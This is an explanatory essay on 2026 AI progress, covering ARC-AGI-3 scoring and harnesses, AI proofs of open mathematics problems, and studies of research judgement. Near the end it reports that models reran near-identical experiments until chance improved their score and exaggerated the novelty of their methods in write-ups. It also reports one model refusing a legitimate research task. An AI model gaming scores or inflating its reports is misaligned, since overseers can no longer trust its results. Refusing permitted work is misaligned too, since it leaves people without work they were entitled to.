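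Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't fully solve this problem if they resemble the public ones. A company can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. A new task will then probably be close to one the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with both early versions, intentionally or not. By Chollet's definition, skill that comes from so much practice is weak evidence of intelligence.

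### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the tasks with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Models receive a few sentences telling them that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to send a move.

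A player therefore has to experiment, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan a route to it. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of a separate program for each.

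Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 secret games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The secret games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones. Lukas Donkers, one of the developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that if the secret games leaked, AI companies could train their models on them.

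To find out whether people could learn the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

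### The efficiency score

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as on whether it wins. For each level it finishes, the testers divide a human baseline by the number of actions the model took, and square the result:

- 10 human actions, 20 by the model: (10/20)² = 25%
- 10 human actions, 100 by the model: (10/100)² = 1%

Squaring penalises a model that wins by blind trial and error. In official runs, the testers also stop a model once it has used five times the baseline. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a limit.

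Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or about 67%.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but switched because one lucky early choice could set a standard that good play couldn't match. The median excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% is better than the average person's. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

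### From under 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% when the games came out. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.2% for that model in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Progress was about twice as fast as Chollet had expected, according to a remark of his quoted on Hacker News.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
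|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | – | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It was presumably measured with Anthropic's settings, since the same list gives the higher of GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores.

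ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, which might need far more exploration even when it solved a game. The paper reports that this expectation was wrong, though the foundation still thinks it holds for brute-force methods. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

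### What the harness changes

OpenAI had studied the effect of the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

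OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much as before.

Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. On the standard harness it scored 17.5% with a little private reasoning and 35.2% with none. It probably scored higher with none because it put more of its thinking into the notes, which it was allowed to keep. With OpenAI's settings it scored 96.7% even without private reasoning.

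A harness can also give a model too much help. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. Some of the insight behind the higher score came from the researchers. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, therefore rejects harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost.

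OpenAI's settings meet that standard. They let the model remember its own thoughts, as human players can, and give it no information about the games. 99.9% is therefore the fairer measure of whether a machine can learn unfamiliar rules as efficiently as people do. The standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the rise was from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. In July, Sol trailed Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness, by 7.8% to 30.2%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then claimed the lead with Sol's 38.3%, although that score came from the easier public games.

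### A notation for each game

On the standard harness, Astra depended on its notes, which it wrote in a compact code it invented as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. In another, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its position, that it was carrying nothing and which way it faced. The foundation had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Claude Opus 5 had earlier written equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

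These notes contain symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. "P" designates the player's position, because the model's next move depends on it. The model interprets "extend8 to3" by carrying it out. Both sides of the dispute over symbols can cite this notation, as they can the variables inside Llama, because no engineer supplied it.

The notation may not be essential to Astra's success, since the model did better when it could also use its private reasoning. That reasoning might use the same shorthand, but OpenAI doesn't show it to the testers.

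Explicit programs made a much larger difference to earlier models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games, with the stronger model replaying games that had gone badly. Two months later, Astra did as well on the harder secret games without a tool for running code.

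When testers did give Astra such a tool, it wrote its own software. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. Astra and its programs together form a hybrid system, and the people who took the test had no comparable help.

### Practice, cost and closed worlds

The secret games make it hard to memorise answers, but companies can still train models on games of the same general kind. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 while building the model. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, which suggests that it recognised the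 type of game. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated slip, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, though by much less. Practice therefore probably explains some but not all of the gain on ARC-AGI-3. Human players also bring experience from other games, and nobody has measured how much it matters. Ning's results predate Astra, so they can't show how much practice helped it.

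Cost is a weaker objection than it was in September. Astra's 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 secret games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $75 a game, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% at about $27 a game.

People remain far cheaper if we count only the electricity their brains use, which the foundation puts at less than a tenth of a cent per game. The efficiency score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only moves, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before each move without losing a point. Astra learned from less experience than the median player, but the score doesn't show that it needed less computation.

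The most serious limitation is that the games contain only problems with fixed rules, where the same move in the same position always has the same result and a designer has built in a solution. Success is good evidence that a system can abstract from limited experience, but little evidence that it can find a new idea that no designer has built in, or judge which problems are worth solving. The foundation acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and is considering how to test open-ended innovation.

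The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it released the games, it said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so critics can't fairly accuse it of changing the standard by keeping to that position after Astra's result. But in its March report, the foundation also said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation, leading to innovations that change a whole field, were "still well outside our reach". Within six months Astra had shown the efficient adaptation, at least in small games.

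## What AI's solutions to open problems show

Open problems in mathematics are the strongest test so far of whether machines can find new ideas because, unlike ARC games, they have no known solutions.

A solution shows insight if the machine supplied a new idea that people can use again. A correct solution isn't enough, because a machine can sometimes find one by trying every possibility, as it could with the 31 dominoes.

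A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some had been solved years earlier. Such mislabeling is much less likely with famous problems, because so many experts follow them.

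### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with neighbouring points a fifth of a unit apart, five steps along a row cover exactly one unit. So do three steps along and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, each point far enough from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away. If neighbours are 1/65 of a unit apart, it has 36. But a finer grid needs many more points, so the number of pairs grows only a little faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed power greater than 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that power once n is large enough.

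An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that some sets of n points have at least n^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance, with ε about 6×10^-38. Although this ε is tiny, any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture.

Mathematicians can write each grid point as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, since it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Squaring 2 + i gives 3 + 4i, which is the step of three along and four up. Erdős got more directions by using more primes that split this way, such as 13. The model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, where each of those primes splits into more and more factors. Each factor adds a choice, and the number of directions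 these choices produce together grows faster than the drawbacks of using larger systems. The points of these systems form a grid in many dimensions, and projecting part of it onto a plane gives the arrangement.

OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, and the model chose the approach. It produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with the help of a coding agent. The new element was to let the number systems grow without limit. The model didn't invent those systems, and earlier mathematicians had used similar ones to design codes and pack spheres. Bloom thinks people missed the construction because one good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things:

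- spend a lot of time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove something that Erdős firmly believed
- expect other number systems to be worth the effort
- know enough about them to see that existing theorems could finish the job.

The model did all four. Other people could also use its idea. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, a week later, researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. The references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) show that a public effort to find the best value of ε began the day after OpenAI's announcement. The unit distance result therefore passes the test, though Bloom notes that it produced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

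### 372 problems in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others.

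The model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. thezvi (2026) quotes an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". OpenAI's researchers therefore chose the problems but in most cases seem to have left the approach to the model.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looked for new ideas in the manuscripts on 38 of the most prominent problems. An AI system read each proof, picked out its main devices and searched for earlier versions of them. It graded some devices as new and many others as new combinations of known ones. These grades are provisional because an AI system assigned them and its searches were incomplete.

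One technique graded as new settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. This version asks whether a procedure can tell, for any equation built from whole numbers, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions. They had tried to extend this result to fractions by using equations to define the whole numbers among the fractions, but failed to find such a definition. The model's proof doesn't need one. It assumes that a procedure for fractions exists and uses it to run a series of tests alongside an ordinary search for a whole-number solution. If there is no whole-number solution, one of the tests eventually shows this. A procedure for fractions would therefore also give a procedure for whole numbers, which is impossible.

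The model seems to have restructured the problem as well as found a new idea, since it gave up a goal that specialists had pursued for decades. However, the proof has no Lean version and depends on two other new results from the same release.

Some of the ideas have already proved reusable. Xie took a lemma from a manuscript about circuits three layers deep and used it to prove a limit on circuits of any fixed depth. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised an old trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Nobody had thought of using it on those problems, and he calls both solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

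### A code that nobody recognised

The Unique Games Conjecture is about a colouring puzzle on a network of dots joined by lines. A rule on each line determines the colour of one end from the colour of the other. If a colouring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by picking a colour for one dot and following the rules from there. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if a few rules have to be broken, and that it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which almost all the rules can hold from one in which almost none can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also solve thousands of others that seem to have no fast method.

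The conjecture matters because it implies that even slightly improving on the best known approximations is NP-hard for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. OpenAI's October release included a proof, which also has a Lean version.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the model "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing a message with so much repetition that checking a few places reveals whether someone has tampered with it. Proofs in this field often use the long code or a shorter relative. Moshkovitz said the model's code was neither and called it "alien craziness".

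Xie's survey also graded the code as new. The rest of the proof is less original, because the code lets the model apply an existing theorem unchanged.

This is the best evidence that a machine has produced an idea experts don't recognise. But Moshkovitz gave her verdict on the night of the release, before anyone had fully understood the proof. She found the paper so badly written that she needed OpenAI's Astra to extract its main claims. She still suspects that a more natural code would work. She expects people to learn a lot from the proof, but nobody had yet used the new code for anything else.

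### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, those divisible only by themselves and 1, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula predicts how many there are below any number x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the prediction is wrong by at most roughly the square root of x. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where a function called the zeta function equals zero.

OpenAI's October release proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. The weaker version allows the prediction to be off by about 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis allows an error of only about 100 million. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that proving the weaker version would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize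 in mathematics.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis and a more general version. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed it the next day. They checked that the code stated the right hypothesis, contained no hidden assumptions and passed several independently written proof checkers.

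According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge set the direction and Claude proposed important ideas for combining known methods. Alpöge began in earnest on 6 October and tried several approaches. A combination of known methods led to the breakthrough on 15 November, and the general version followed a day later. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

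The central ideas of Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis are only starting to become clear. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which connects the primes to geometric objects called elliptic curves. One main idea uses a conflict between divisibility and size. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024 in size, so a proof that it is smaller would be a contradiction. Claude and Alpöge's proof builds more complicated objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and this conflict leads to the square root in the hypothesis.

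On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions for other number systems, assuming three theorems instead of proving them in Lean. The method is therefore already being reused. How much of the insight was Claude's is less clear, because a mathematician guided the search for six weeks. But the steps that Alpöge couldn't fully explain probably didn't come from him.

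### The count so far

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The count doesn't separate what AI systems did alone from what people did with their help, but nothing else changed in those six months that could plausibly explain such a jump.

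In August 2026, the research group METR looked for signs that discovery was speeding up. It checked five well-known lists and found only three problems that AI had helped solve that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and a Claude model had shown to be false in three or more dimensions.

METR also tracked a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered this number by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25.

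### Could it be brute force?

A machine that tries enough possibilities will sometimes succeed by luck. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample "without needing 'deep insight'", though he did not say the model had done this.

The later record doesn't fit that explanation well. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

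The amount of computation is also evidence against brute-force search. On average, each October result took about as much computation as three hours of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a serious attempt at a proof takes 10,000 tokens, 20 million would cover 2,000 attempts. A proof that involves ten decisions with ten options each has ten billion possible routes, and most of these proofs involve far more, so the model must have been choosing its attempts well.

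Some results took much more computing power. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. This took 88 hours and about 10,000 agents, but even that many agents could explore only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments.

Luck is also a poor explanation because another system reached the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that organises many agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its developers gave the program the unit distance problem and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had drafted an argument with the same central structure as OpenAI's. The test was a little easier than the original because the developers already knew that the problem had a solution, but two models from different companies are still unlikely to find the same unusual construction by chance.

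The brute-force explanation is still partly true. Bloom thinks AI gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that a person would dismiss as a waste of time. Computing power can therefore help a machine find new ideas by letting it pursue unlikely ones without using up a year of a person's time, though the machine still has to recognise which of them are working.

### Old ideas in new combinations

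Critics can also say that the models only recombine what people already know. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said the quasi-Riemann proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with". He told Hindustan Times that those people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. In Xie's survey, the most common pattern was an established method applied in a new setting, and some proofs reinvented existing devices without citing them.

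Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof goes beyond what experts know. Imagine giving an expert the shortest list of hints that would allow them to find the proof. For the unit distance problem, the list might begin like this:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the grid by using a different number system.
3. Try a series of larger and larger systems, but keep the primes small.

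Gowers guesses that the complete list would be fairly short. He thinks the proof that the mathematicians Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a related conjecture would need a longer list, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. Still, he said he would have recommended the unit distance paper to a leading mathematical journal without hesitation.

By this measure, most of AI's ideas so far may have been a few hints away from what experts knew. That is also true of most human discoveries. A short hint can still be hard to find. The first one on Gowers's list, for example, contradicts what nearly everyone believed.

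The code in the Unique Games proof is harder to explain as recombination, and Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the Riemann proof was a conceptual breakthrough.

Critics have a stronger case when they say that no AI system has yet built a new theory. Mathematicians sometimes invent a framework of concepts that makes many problems easier, as negative numbers made it possible to subtract three from two. Xie found no new theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern number theory and geometry. Mathematicians rarely produce one either, and the October model was working on particular problems rather than building theories. But many people would consider theory-building the deepest kind of insight in mathematics, and there is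 no clear example so far of AI doing it.

### What people contributed

The amount of human help varied widely. Alpöge guided Claude for weeks, while most of the October problems reportedly needed only one prompt. The one-prompt claim is hard to check because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that people should treat single-prompt claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

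An earlier result from Anthropic shows that a model can need little guidance. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it found a new result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians then checked the result.

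A result obtained with a simple prompt can still depend on a lot of expertise. METR points out that experts may have chosen the problem, trained the model and verified the answer. Choosing which problems matter takes research judgement, and a list of famous open problems reflects the judgement of generations of mathematicians. But an expert who picks a problem has not supplied the idea that solves it.

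It would be more damaging if a model had seen the idea in someone's unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic who was working on the Navier–Stokes problem with an Anthropic researcher suggested this had happened with OpenAI's solution, which OpenAI denies. The dispute makes that solution weaker evidence of machine insight than the others. But unpublished work can't explain hundreds of solutions across most areas of mathematics, because the people who found them first would have had to keep them all secret and then not claim them.

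### Failures and checkable answers

OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or just over 9%. If 63% of those were full solutions, it fully solved about 6% of the total. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that when OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, the company's Noam Brown acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success.

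A list of the failures would help, because it would show what kinds of idea the model can't find. The successes still count without one, since a single new idea is enough to refute the claim that machines can never have one. People also fail at nearly every famous problem they attempt. djbinder's count is more useful than OpenAI's for comparing machines with people, because its ranking depends on what mathematicians discuss, not on what the companies choose to announce.

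Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof checker can catch a model's bad guesses at once. In medicine or materials science, a bad guess may take months to expose, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI can produce good new ideas in those fields. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might still struggle to plan a wedding even after solving the hardest mathematical problems.

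But easy checking doesn't explain everything. For Astra's ten August results, the model found the arguments before translating them into Lean, so the checker did not guide the search. METR also found in August that progress in optimisation, such as making solvers and chess programs faster, had not clearly accelerated, although a computer can check improvements there just as easily.

### A proof without an explanation

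Until recently, mathematicians could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so checking it gave them some idea of why the result was true. With Lean, they can verify a proof without understanding it. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. He warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helped to verify the proof, said that people know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is".

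The length was a poor guide to the difficulty. Alpöge first said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also called the code "full of garbage". Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and it still proves the same theorems. They also made a more readable version of about 300,000 lines.

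Even 76,000 lines of code do not amount to an explanation. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein has written a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems, but several steps still lack a proof that people can easily follow. Alpöge expects someone to find a much simpler approach that makes most of his argument unnecessary.

First proofs are often clumsy, whoever finds them. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes how this happened with a conjecture about balancing collections of vectors. The first proof was quite technical and relied on heavy machinery. Others removed much of the machinery, and Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof. If the Riemann proof is simplified in the same way, people may eventually understand it well, but for now they know the theorem is true and understand little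 about why.

This matters more for the Riemann hypothesis than for most problems, because almost nobody doubted that it was true. Maynard said mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prized such problems partly because they were "pretty sure" a solution would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Rubinstein's account suggests that the proof contains such a connection, between primes and elliptic curves, but specialists have only begun to examine the proof.

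Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's account, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. This comparison is generous to Alpöge and slightly understates Claude's contribution, since finding one correct book among so many useless ones is most of the work.

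Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before. They are still working through it, so nobody knows yet whether it is right. If it is, human insight was also enough to prove the hypothesis, and mathematicians will be able to compare how well Masullo's proof and Claude's explain why the result is true. Claude's achievement would still stand unless Claude had seen Masullo's work, which nobody has suggested.

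The broader complaint is that AI companies are using up problems without adding to anyone's understanding. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. They warned that treating open problems as tests for new models could shut down lines of research before they produced new techniques or questions. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Quanta's mathematics editor, Jordana Cepelewicz, says that mathematicians struggling with a problem often find tools and questions they weren't looking for, while AI models "just skip to the end". The blog post *Slopocalypse* accuses OpenAI of collecting the credit that mathematicians give for solved problems without providing the new understanding that the credit was meant to reward.

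Aaronson shares some of these worries but disagrees that companies should leave the problems alone, because anyone is entitled to try to solve them. He also expects that mathematicians who understand the ideas in the 372 solutions will be able to do many new things with them. The unit distance result supports this expectation, since people understood the proof within days and quickly used it, but that proof was much shorter than most of the later ones.

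The letter and Aaronson's reply are about what people understand. There is little evidence on whether the models understand their own proofs. When Moshkovitz asked Astra what the Unique Games proof established about its strange new code, it combined claims scattered through the paper into sensible statements. Claude removed more than 99% of the Riemann code without breaking the proof, which requires some grasp of which parts depend on which, although Lean could show at once if a deletion went wrong. Stronger evidence would be a short explanation that makes the result seem natural to a specialist and suggests what else must be true. Nobody, including Claude, has yet given one for the Riemann hypothesis.

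## Studies of research judgement

People chose nearly all the open problems that AI solved in 2026. Many who accept those solutions now think human insight lies in knowing which questions deserve years of work and which ideas to drop. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that some AI optimists and some critics believe nobody can teach this kind of taste to a machine.

One practical reason to believe them is that models learn best from plentiful examples or from answers that a program can check. In *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, wenbo-io points out that choosing one research question over another provides neither.

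A physics test gives the view some support. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world-class expert almost a day. In several cases the physicists marked its answer wrong and then found the mistake in their own solution. But the problems required only known methods, and the article says that models are still worse at picking an important problem, asking the right question and seeing when to change direction.

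*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, divides it into choosing which problem to work on and choosing how to approach that problem. Most of the evidence so far is about the second skill.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research judgement separately from programming skill, because a better programmer can beat someone with better judgement. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every participant. The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each task allows 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip.

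Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard, so a model had to beat the best of about three people rather than the best of all 24.

The score is the expert's computation time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and averaged 2.3 on the other seven, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had scored 0.07.

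This is good evidence that a machine can now judge what to try next as well as an expert can, at least when the goal is fixed, but it doesn't show that the machine can invent. An AI system sorted 540 of the models' final entries by originality and found none with an important component that was new to the literature. The experts' entries had none either. The tasks probably left little room for invention, because a person had to be able to do well on each one within 40 hours of computing.

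The models also had a running score to guide their work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts always had the score, so nobody knows how much their results would have fallen without it.

People kept one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

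wenbo-io once thought AI could never learn taste, and changed sides because of an Anthropic study of real research sessions. The next step that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed beat the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and for Claude Mythos the figure was 60%. Researchers at AI companies already hand over many such choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes people as still central to AI development. Such statements are about how much people delegate, which is weak evidence of how good the decisions are.

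### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test for Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new way of training a language model after its first stage of training. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method, unknown to either model, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

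Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% if you ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved almost none of it. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by luck, and both exaggerated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups.

Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The human method seems to have been in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still didn't match its results. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the method, got several bad results and abandoned it, even though it works.

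The comparison sets a high standard for the models because Owen and Bye chose a method that had succeeded. Most researchers who tried to invent a successful method in the same time would presumably fail too, but the test did not include a group of people attempting the task.

### Writing a whole paper

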